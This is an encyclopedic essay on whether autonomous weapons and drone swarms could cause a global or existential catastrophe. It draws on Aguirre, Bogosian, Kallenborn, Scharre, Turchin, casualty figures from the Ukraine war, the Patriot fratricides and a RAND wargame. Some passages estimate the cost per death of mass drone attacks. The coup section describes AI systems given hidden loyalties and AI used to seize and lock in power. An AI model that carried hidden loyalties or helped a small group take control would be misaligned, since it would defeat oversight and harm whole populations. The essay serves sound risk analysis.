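# Whether autonomous weapons could cause a global or existential catastrophe

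## What autonomous weapons are, and what would count as a catastrophe

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used narrow versions for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, and the war in Ukraine has pushed engineers on both sides to develop drones that can find targets on their own. Most public debate is about whether it is legal and moral to let a machine kill people, and who is responsible for its mistakes. A smaller group of researchers studies how much harm these weapons could do. Some think the weapons could kill millions of people, start a war that nobody chose, or help cause a nuclear war. Others argue that the danger is real but falls well short of that.

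### Drawing the boundary

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense, which issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full wording. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which can pick a target and fire without that person's input. So a weapon can count as autonomous while somebody watches it, as long as it doesn't need somebody to choose the target. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, contrary to a common belief, the directive does not require a "human in the loop".

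People outside the Pentagon use terms for autonomous weapons loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* lists four labels, from "semi-autonomous" to "agentic warfare", that people routinely treat as the same thing. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, though the text was not yet public.

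A remotely piloted drone is easy to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sit at a ground station, fly the aircraft over a satellite link and decide when to release a missile. Many drones in Ukraine are more automated. The operator picks the target and software steers the last stretch, which helps when jamming breaks the radio link. Under the Pentagon's definitions, these drones are still only semi-autonomous. The original Department of Defense directive of 2012 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from looking for new targets if they lost contact with their operators.

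Automatic defensive guns technically meet the definition of autonomous weapons. The Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon on many warships, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without an order from the crew. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, note that dozens of countries have used such guns for years. The gun stays on the ship it defends and fires at fast objects coming towards it. The 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases in this way, but not to select people as targets. Almost nobody who warns of catastrophe has these guns in mind. The warnings are about weapons that travel to an area and search for targets there.

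Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions to a human commander, but do not fire weapons themselves. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military planned its logistics with one called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, said that this program alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. A deadlier example is the Israeli military's use of AI to identify targets in Gaza. *What happens when war gets automated?*, published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and funds work on these risks, says the software let the military find and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. Commanders who approve targets at close to that rate have little time to check each one, even though the decision to strike is formally theirs.

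This last boundary matters because much of the nuclear worry concerns military AI that is not a weapon: programs that read sensor data, warn of an attack or advise a leader on how to respond. A treaty banning every autonomous weapon could leave these programs in place. The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts this boundary. His paper *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) covers systems that combine AI with physical armaments and excludes AI that helps with strategy or target identification. Maas and colleagues cover both autonomous weapons and military AI that is not a weapon. They think drone swarms, meaning many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate towards a shared objective, are not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI in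 and around nuclear forces has a significantly higher potential to do so.

### The yardstick

A large asteroid would pass any threshold for a global catastrophe by a wide margin, but an attack with autonomous weapons might plausibly kill a hundred thousand people, or two million, so whether it counts depends on the threshold. In an influential early definition, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković said that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss would. Maas and colleagues count an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across several regions of the world, within anything from minutes to several years. Their definition is more useful for weapons because it settles cases that the older one leaves open.

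This threshold is also higher than it sounds. Aguirre estimates that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people and injure about 400,000. That would fall short in both the number of casualties and their geographic spread. The Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s killed about a million people by the higher estimates, but all in one region.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. A war could kill a billion people without being existential, if the survivors rebuilt. A world dictatorship whose soldiers and police were machines that never refused an order might take power with few deaths and still be an existential catastrophe, if nobody could ever remove it. This is usually called lock-in, a regime or state of the world that later generations cannot undo. The death toll alone therefore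 doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential, and some of the strongest claims about autonomous weapons are not about death tolls.

Maas and colleagues also separate military AI that is itself a catastrophic risk from military AI that contributes to one. If a drone swarm kills a million people, the swarm is the direct cause. If a clash between two robotic fleets frightens a government into launching nuclear missiles, the fleets are a risk factor, because they made the catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. One can test a claim about direct killing using figures for drones, explosives, hit rates and money, whereas testing a claim about a risk factor requires estimating how much a weapon changes the odds of a war that has never happened.

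That shift can outweigh everything else, as a comparison by Aguirre brings out. Suppose a war between human armies kills *H* soldiers and has a probability *p* of growing into a nuclear exchange that kills *N* people. Now replace the soldiers with machines. Nobody dies in the ranks, but the probability of a nuclear exchange changes to *q*. Expected deaths go from *H* + *pN* to *qN*, so the machines do net harm whenever

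(*q* − *p*) × *N* > *H*.

An increase of one in 20,000 in the probability of nuclear war would be enough to cancel out the benefit of saving 50,000 soldiers, if the war killed one billion people, the low end of Aguirre's range. The algebra is sound, but it also works in reverse, so a decrease of the same size would alone make autonomous weapons worth having. The result depends on the change in probability, *q* − *p*, which nobody can observe, and sceptics doubt even that it is positive.

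### The dispute

The Future of Life Institute did much to make autonomous weapons a public cause. In August 2017 Elon Musk and more than a hundred other experts asked the United Nations for a ban. That November the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. The institute wanted to ban lethal weapons that target people, not all autonomous weapons. Aguirre describes varying proposals for weapons that attack crewed vehicles and bases, and little concern about systems such as automated defences on ships.

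Some resistance came from effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good, and who might have been allies because as a group they take existential risk seriously. In 2017 Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, told them on their online forum to stay out of the campaign against autonomous weapons. Bogosian argued that nobody had shown the weapons would cause more war or make crises less stable, and that military work on AI might even improve safety because weapons face strict demands for reliability. In a longer review in 2019, Bogosian thought the weapons somewhat more likely to do good than harm, and wanted critics to worry less about accidents and more about who would control such weapons in a domestic power struggle. Aguirre replied to the sceptics in 2020, and began by saying that he had never seen their argument made in writing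 in any detail, although Bogosian had already published both pieces.

Aguirre argues that small anti-personnel drones could kill on a mass scale directly, and calls some of them weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill a great many people with very little support. Guns, tanks and aircraft don't qualify, because the deaths they cause grow roughly in proportion to the number of people operating them. Aguirre also estimates that the drones' cost per death would rival that of nuclear weapons, and argues that mass use would be more tempting because they could select victims by ethnic group, uniform or face and would leave the conquered territory almost undamaged. A commenter on Bogosian's first post had already made the point about manpower. In reply to the objection that a bullet kills someone for a quarter of a dollar, the commenter said that the main cost of a shooting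 is labour.

Aguirre also argues that autonomous weapons could lead to war between great powers, and considers this probably the more worrying danger. States that risk no soldiers may attack more readily. Large militaries could lose an advantage that took decades of spending to build. And when machines fight machines, events might move too fast for the people nominally in charge to control. Autonomous weapons are a risk factor here, because most of the deaths would come from the wider war, especially a nuclear one.

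Some writers find autonomous weapons troubling but are unconvinced that they pose an existential risk. Maas and colleagues call swarms concerning, but think production limits and costs make them uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction, at least in the near term. Bogosian is less worried. In a 2017 post, Bogosian concedes that faster machines could speed up an outbreak of violence, but argues that a clash between machines should be easier to settle, because a government can accept money for a wrecked robot but not for a dead soldier. The 2019 review adds that if half of those who die in wars are civilians, a war fought entirely by machines would kill half as many people, so wars would have to more than double in number before total deaths rose.

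That sum treats wars as interchangeable, and the camps disagree mainly about this assumption. Bogosian's reasoning is persuasive for ordinary wars. It is much weaker if most of the expected deaths would come from one rare nuclear war, because a small change in the odds of that war would then matter more than the soldiers saved in other wars. The two sides are closer on lock-in than their conclusions suggest. A ruler who wins a domestic power struggle with machines that cannot mutiny is closer to a regime that nobody can remove, and it was the sceptic who wanted more attention paid to that risk.

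### How much autonomy weapons have in 2026

Both sides in the Ukraine war now put AI into attack drones, but they have used it widely only for the last part of the flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an August investigation by The New York Times, says that until then the machine vision in wide use had only locked on to targets an operator had already chosen. Drones that choose their own targets were still experimental. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine was testing its own in Crimea.

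One of the Russian drones killed three civilians on 6 July. According to Meduza, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and as it approaches, it chooses its own final target there, such as a propane tank, which its makers trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that this drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

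The evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the computers in two other drones, and the Times did not publish a picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed. But the investigators found no antenna for an operator's signals, and the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting by radio, so it probably had no remote pilot. If the account is right, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, though a person had already limited its choice of target to a single site.

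Ukraine appears to have used autonomous weapons earlier, against soldiers. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a report for the Swiss news site Watson, describes a test two years before in which a Ukrainian unit killed Russian troops and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were flying a drone named the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). NPR calls the drone autonomous, but that label alone does not establish whether a person or the drone picks the target. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

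Institutions are moving more slowly than the engineers. Founders Pledge described the US military's Autonomous Warfare Command as established in April 2026, but officials were still setting it up in December, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In November, governments at the UN talks agreed to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

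## Whether drone swarms could kill millions or keep a regime in power

### One person, many weapons

The fear that drones could kill millions rests on Aguirre's point that one person could use a great many of them with very little support. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) quotes Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, who argues that such weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". If so, the death toll would depend mainly on how many drones someone could buy.

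Aguirre worked out what that might cost. He thought that factories could eventually make small anti-personnel drones for about $100 each. If half of them fail, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling that to pay for delivery gives $400 a death, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The same rate gives these totals for larger numbers:

| Deaths | Drones | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million |
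| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million |
| 10 million | 20 million | $4 billion |
| Everyone alive (about 8.2 billion) | about 16 billion | about $3.3 trillion |

Nearly all governments could afford the first three prices. Four billion dollars is less than a third of what the US Navy paid for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*. The last price is more than the roughly $2.7 trillion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates the whole world spent on its armed forces in 2024. On Aguirre's numbers, price is a serious obstacle to killing everyone but not to killing ten million people.

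This calculation, though, uses the same 50% success rate whether the attacker launches 200,000 drones or 20 million. The first 200,000 might catch people unaware, but by the time the rest arrived, people would have gone indoors and armies would be shooting back.

Kallenborn, a consultant who wrote his study for a US Air Force research centre, asked whether drone swarms belong in the same class as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He compared them on how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill. He argued that swarms could pass any threshold for mass harm because an attacker can always add more drones. He also thought that, in the near term, a swarm choosing its own targets could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle. Swarms resemble conventional weapons in how they kill, because drones use ordinary bullets and explosives. He concluded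 that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, but that swarms whose targets a person approves are not.

Classing these swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under the treaties that ban such weapons from the seabed and outer space, because those treaties don't define the term. The label might also change how the public responds to an attack. Kallenborn cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

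Kallenborn later wrote that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing tens of thousands of people, but probably not most major nuclear weapons. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of a talk he gave, published by the University of Maryland research centre START, compares swarms with chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear weapons. An attack of that size would have to happen ten times or more, in several regions, to reach the threshold for a global catastrophe.

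The claim that swarms can pass any threshold is also weaker than it sounds. Kallenborn's example is 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles, but 10,000 piloted aircraft with the same load would also kill a great many people. Maas and colleagues point out that if each drone carries more explosive, the supply of explosive becomes the bottleneck. To show how easily swarms grow, Kallenborn notes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, but those flights were light shows. In a footnote to his own study, he says the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a true swarm because they followed preset paths and did not communicate. This matters less for Aguirre's argument, because his arithmetic would work just as well for 200,000 drones that did not communicate.

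### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered the film within weeks. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film good propaganda but a failed argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed, but in a passage reproduced in Mind Matters (2018) he rejected four assumptions about how people would use it: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks.

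Russell and Aguirre wrote a rejoinder with Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn, their colleagues in the Future of Life Institute's campaign. According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that states may well have reasons to build large drone armies, that defending against small drones is hard, and that terrorists could get hold of many of them. Scharre replied again, in a piece excerpted by CNAS (2018), observing that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how institutions will react.

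That seems right, and events have since settled part of the disagreement, with some support for each side. Governments now produce small lethal drones by the million, but they have bought them to fight other armies, whereas the film was about massacring civilians.

Bogosian raised more practical objections in an exchange of comments with Aguirre. A $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, and drones with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At any given moment most people are in buildings or vehicles. An attack would be loud, people would spread the alarm by phone, and the drones' batteries would run down within minutes. In a longer war, people would learn to stay under cover and cities would install defences. Bogosian also thought that no non-state group could build hundreds of thousands of these weapons.

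Aguirre called this speculative. He thought it assumed that attackers would make little progress while every vulnerable place acquired layers of protection, and said that living behind such protection would itself be a heavy burden. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences. They disagreed less about who the attacker might be. For attacks that kill more than a thousand people, Aguirre worried far more about smaller states making or buying the weapons than about terrorist groups, although he warned that weapons sold to a state can end up with others.

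Kallenborn reports that a research centre at Bard College counted 537 products for countering aerial drones, and that guns, lasers, jammers and even nets may work against some swarms. He concludes that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, because a deterrent has to work reliably and an enemy might doubt that a swarm would. But civilians mostly have none of these defences, so swarms could be very dangerous to an undefended town even if they did little to deter a nuclear power.

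### Production after Ukraine

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could make enough lethal drones to cause a global catastrophe within the next decade or so. They cited a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence publisher, that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over ten years. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become possible if the entire consumer industry switched to making weapons.

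The war in Ukraine has overtaken that forecast. Zelenskyy put Ukraine's output for 2024 at 2.2 million drones, and Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million in the same year. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry announced plans to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. A pilot steers these small craft through a video feed, often straight into the target. Ukraine alone planned to buy about 12,000 a day, and each day's purchase would be six times the number of attack drones that Jane's had expected the whole world to buy in ten years. The comparison is a little unfair because Jane's was probably counting larger aircraft, but this argument is about small drones.

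Figures from the same war allow a rough estimate of how many drones it takes to kill or wound one person. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, whereas Aguirre had assumed that half would fail. Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that Russian forces suffered about 415,000 dead and wounded in 2025, and Ukrainian officials credited drones with 70 per cent or more of casualties. At 70 per cent, drones caused about 290,000 casualties, or one for roughly every 15 of the 4.5 million drones. If a third of the planned drones never reached the front, the figure is roughly 10 drones per casualty.

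Most casualties survive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties since 2022, including as many as 325,000 deaths. If the same proportion holds for casualties caused by drones, each death took nearly 60 drones. The ministry planned to spend about $2.6 billion, or $580 a drone, so each death cost around $33,000, some 80 times Aguirre's figure. At this rate, killing a million people would take 57 million drones and $33 billion, and Ukraine would need more than twelve years to buy that many drones at its planned 2025 pace.

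These calculations could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. They assume Ukraine bought all the drones it planned to buy, rely on estimates by one side and its allies, and leave out other kinds of drone that kill soldiers. They also count every drone as if it had been aimed at people, although many were aimed at vehicles, equipment and buildings.

The first drones to attack an unprepared city might kill at a much higher rate than drones do in Ukraine, because soldiers at the front spread out, dig in, wear armour and jam radio signals, and the city's residents would not. But Ukrainian pilots work from positions a few kilometres away, with fresh supplies and years of practice, and somebody attacking a distant city would lack these advantages. People steered nearly all of the drones in Ukraine, so the figures don't show whether one person could direct thousands, which is the point Russell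 and Aguirre care about most.

By April 2025, UN human rights monitors had verified that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 in the war. Those numbers are small compared with the number of drones, but most of the pilots were attacking soldiers, so the numbers are weak evidence of what an army could do if it set out to kill civilians.

Production limits are therefore a much weaker reason to doubt that drones could carry out an attack on the scale of Hiroshima, and a somewhat weaker reason to doubt that they could kill a million people. If we replace Aguirre's $100 drone with Ukraine's $580 one and keep his other assumptions, killing one person costs about $2,300 and killing a million costs $2.3 billion. A major power could afford that, or even $33 billion.

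Major powers have a less obvious reason to use swarms for mass killing, because they already own other weapons that could do it. Maas and colleagues compare swarms with those weapons. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. If each warhead killed the 200,000 people in Aguirre's San Francisco example, that would be about $80 a death, a fifth of his figure for drones, though this excludes the enormous cost of developing the weapons. Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 UN study that put the cost of causing civilian casualties at $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological. They consider those figures badly out of date, and think swarms would do worse than most of the alternatives, though not dramatically.

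Their comparison is weaker for a state without nuclear weapons. Drones need no uranium or plutonium, and Maas and colleagues accept that this could make swarms easier to obtain. The most plausible mass killing with drones may be an attack by a middling power on a neighbour or its own people. That could be one of the worst crimes in history and still not count as a global catastrophe, because it would happen in one region.

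### Killing everyone

Alexey Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, recast the usual objections to extinction by drone as conditions that would have to be met for it to happen. He began with a crude model in which the population is ten billion, drones cost $30 each, every drone kills one person and delivery is free. Even then, killing everyone would cost $300 billion. Turchin assumed a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price would have to fall to $10 a drone, or perhaps below $1 to allow for failures.

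Price is only one of Turchin's conditions. Defences would also have to lag behind attacks, and a cold war, a world war or something similar would have to push governments into building huge swarms that could kill civilians. The most advanced forms of AI would have to arrive after the drone armies, because otherwise they would pose the larger danger. Even then, somebody would have to send the drones against all of humanity, by accident or on purpose. Turchin put the chance of extinction this way at about 1 per cent. He gave no calculation, so the number is best read as his opinion that the danger is small but worth some attention.

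Turchin thought that advances in manufacturing could allow the production of tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Ukraine, one of the largest producers, planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. At that rate, building the 16 billion in the last row of the table would take more than 3,500 years. AI has also advanced much faster than cheap robots have spread, which makes his condition that AI arrives late harder to meet. For both reasons, 1 per cent is probably too high.

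Turchin was more worried about drones as one part of a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. Each weapon would reach people the others missed, and survivors of one might be too weak to withstand the next. He noted that humanity could recover even if drones killed nine people in ten. Extinction would require several disasters at once.

### Machines that never refuse an order

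Maas and colleagues thought the use of autonomous weapons for repression or genocide at home needed more study. Kallenborn warned that swarms might appeal to genocidal states. A government using drones this way would not have to reach other continents or defeat another army. It might not have to kill many people either, if the threat alone kept everyone else obedient.

Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them, and those people can turn against the government in a way that machines built to obey the leader would not. Bogosian's worry about domestic power struggles draws on cases in which soldiers or police did so. Some soldiers broke away during the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, and in Bolivia in 2019 the army and police pushed President Evo Morales to step down.

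Bogosian did not think the outcome was certain to be bad. Rebels might also get AI. Heavy use of machines against a population could turn more people against the government, as armoured vehicles have done in some counterinsurgencies. Some rebellions leave a country worse off, so a more stable state is not always worse. Bogosian even expected slightly fewer mass killings by governments, arguing that the people who carried out the worst ones rarely objected to their orders, while machines would not add cruelty of their own. The evidence for that last argument comes only from massacres that happened, so it excludes any that never began because a ruler doubted that the army would obey.

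Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, that somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, and that a small group could get sole access to the most capable AI. A plotter would not need to automate a whole army, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

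In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions or billions of armed drones, directed by very powerful AI, that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen. He also thinks democracies have legitimate uses for autonomous weapons, including defending themselves against autocracies, but worries that an elected government could turn them on its own people.

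A regime could stay in power with far fewer than billions of drones. A government that wanted one armed machine for every hundred of its 50 million people would need 500,000, about six weeks' worth of the drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. The number of machines is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it is to killing millions, but what the machines can do is a larger one. Most of Ukraine's attack drones can be used only once, and they need a pilot and a target that someone has already found. Controlling a city for years would take machines that can patrol, recognise people, respond to crowds and keep working, and nobody has fielded an army of those.

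Even a regime with autonomous weapons would for a while need people to build and repair them and update their software, and those workers could strike or commit sabotage just as soldiers can mutiny. Davidson and colleagues and Amodei are mostly concerned with a future in which AI does that work as well. Until then, a ruler with these weapons would depend on a small group of technicians instead of a large army, and the technicians would be easier to watch and pay off.

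A regime defended by autonomous weapons could still end, because dictators die, their heirs fight over the succession, and foreign powers intervene. A dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it survived every change of leader and either covered the world or was safe from every rival. Obedient machines make mutiny less likely, but they would also obey whoever won a palace coup. Making a regime permanent would therefore take much more than an army of robots, probably including AI that could run the economy and the state.

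Bogosian suggested that, in the meantime, autonomous weapons should refuse to target their own country's people under any circumstances. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse to take part in coups, and want several bodies to share control of it so that no leader can quietly change whom it obeys. Sharing control is more important, since a leader who can rewrite the software without anyone else's approval can also remove these rules.

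## Whether weapons acting at machine speed could start a war nobody chose

Unlike a massacre or a coup, a war could start without anyone wanting it. Scharre, who found the *Slaughterbots* scenario unconvincing, takes this risk more seriously. In *Army of None* (2018), he warned of a flash war, in which automated systems interact in ways that start or spread fighting faster than humans can intervene.

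### Machines reacting to machines

Suppose two rival navies send autonomous boats and aircraft into the same strait during a crisis. Each navy has tested its own machines, but not against the other's, because no military gives its software to an enemy. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing vessel, and the other side's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack. That side's machines fire, the machines near the boat fire back, and every machine on both networks receives an accurate warning that the other side is attacking. By the time the supervising officers work out what went wrong, the machines have carried out a hundred more attacks.

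Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) explains why he expects something like this. Engineers can test a weapon in bad weather or rough terrain, but not against every way an enemy might hack it, feed it false data or exploit its behavior. Thousands of soldiers won't all shoot at the wrong target at the same moment, but a fleet of identical drones might, because they share the same software faults. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) went further and called interactions between such systems the greatest risk of military AI, because nobody can model them.

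A human supervisor helps only if there is time to understand the problem. Scharre borrows here from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in complex systems where one failure leads quickly to the next. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the automatic safety systems and the operators all reacted within 13 seconds of the first fault. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another had stuck open.

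Scharre's main example of automated rivals reacting to one another is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, concluded that a trading program had set off the crash by completing in 20 minutes a sale that would normally take several hours. High-frequency trading programs then reacted to the sale and drove prices down further. Other researchers dispute that account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre thinks the example is relevant under either explanation, because an enemy could also manipulate a weapon whose reactions were easy to predict.

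Prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon, after the exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Regulators later added "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. They halted trading more than a thousand times on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that war, unlike a stock market, has "no arbiter to call 'time out'" for both sides at once.

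The crash shows that automated rivals can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is a poor guide to how often weapons would do so. Trading programs interact all day through a shared price, while most weapons never encounter an enemy's, and a navy can keep its machines from firing. Scharre himself told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the shift to large-scale fighting at machine speed might take several decades. Navies have seldom used even their existing air defences in automatic mode in combat.

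Better engineering would reduce some of these dangers, but Aguirre argues that it can't remove the conflict between making a weapon predictable and making it hard to defeat. A commander wants a weapon to behave predictably, which favours simple, fixed rules. But an enemy who works out the rules can defeat the weapon, so its designers have a reason to let it improvise. Since both sides are also competing on speed, Aguirre expects weapons to react to each other unpredictably and too fast for anyone to stop them.

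This dilemma is real, but less strict than he suggests. A drone could vary its route at random and still obey a fixed rule never to fire first on a crewed ship. But an enemy who learned of that rule could exploit it by putting a few sailors on every vessel. Commanders who expected a war would therefore be most tempted to drop the rules that do most to prevent an accidental one.

### The Patriot accidents

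Scharre's report describes how American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles from the ground, destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a battery's software wrongly identified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, as it had in many exercises. The operator trusted the computer and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

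Commanders then kept the batteries on standby. On 2 April one battery falsely detected an incoming missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operator brought the battery to "ready". Because it was in automatic mode, this was effectively an order to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators never determined why it targeted that aircraft.

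Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, killed people on their own side. Yet coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A weapon can be very reliable per encounter and still cause accidents if there are enough encounters. A fault that occurs once in a million encounters would probably never appear in testing, but it has a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in the next million.

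A person approved the attack in the Tornado case, so having "a human in the loop" did not prevent the mistake. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) predicts that supervision will become rubber-stamping as machines leave people less time to decide. But people also stopped the Patriots after each accident, and Scharre argues that a battery nobody could halt might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

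Neither accident involved automated weapons on opposing sides, and neither widened the war. An incident the day after the Tornado was lost comes closer to a flash war. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there. The Patriot incidents are good evidence that automated weapons make lethal mistakes their crews don't catch, but they don't show how often two such weapons would trigger each other.

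### The pressure to go faster

Many American officers want people to stay in control of lethal decisions. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked what would happen if a rival's machines made worse decisions but made them faster. A military that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, so each side, fearing that the other will stop requiring approval, has a reason to do the same.

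Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a further pressure to deploy early. Governments don't know how well AI weapons will perform, so they may overestimate them to avoid falling behind. Only combat tests the weapons fully, so leaders might even look for a conflict to try them in. That last step is speculative. Russia and Ukraine have tested many drones on each other, but neither went to war for that purpose. According to Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre also rejects the idea of an arms race in spending, because AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He thinks militaries are competing to be the first to learn to use it.

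Autonomous weapons might make war easier to start even if they never malfunctioned. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) argues that attacking is politically easier for governments when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Between equally strong states, this could lead to more small clashes, any of which might escalate. A strong state attacking a weak one would face less opposition at home, and the weak state, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Better testing would have helped the Patriot missile systems, but it would make this problem worse, because more capable machines let a government send fewer soldiers.

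Bogosian doubts that the effect is large, since states mostly fight over national interests rather than because fighting has become easier. Bogosian also warns that a lower threshold for conflict doesn't necessarily mean more expected harm. Ten skirmishes between machines could do less damage than one battle between armies, but only if the skirmishes stay small, which is the point in dispute.

### What people did in wargames

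Nobody has observed a flash war, so researchers have tried to simulate the conditions for one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, reports on a wargame set in a future East Asia. China is the region's dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons.

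Fukuda described the game move by move for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020. In the game, the United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, with little effect. It then held exercises with Japan around the disputed Senkaku Islands, with the ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

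Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that before the game, her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. She said it was "a different game" once people died.

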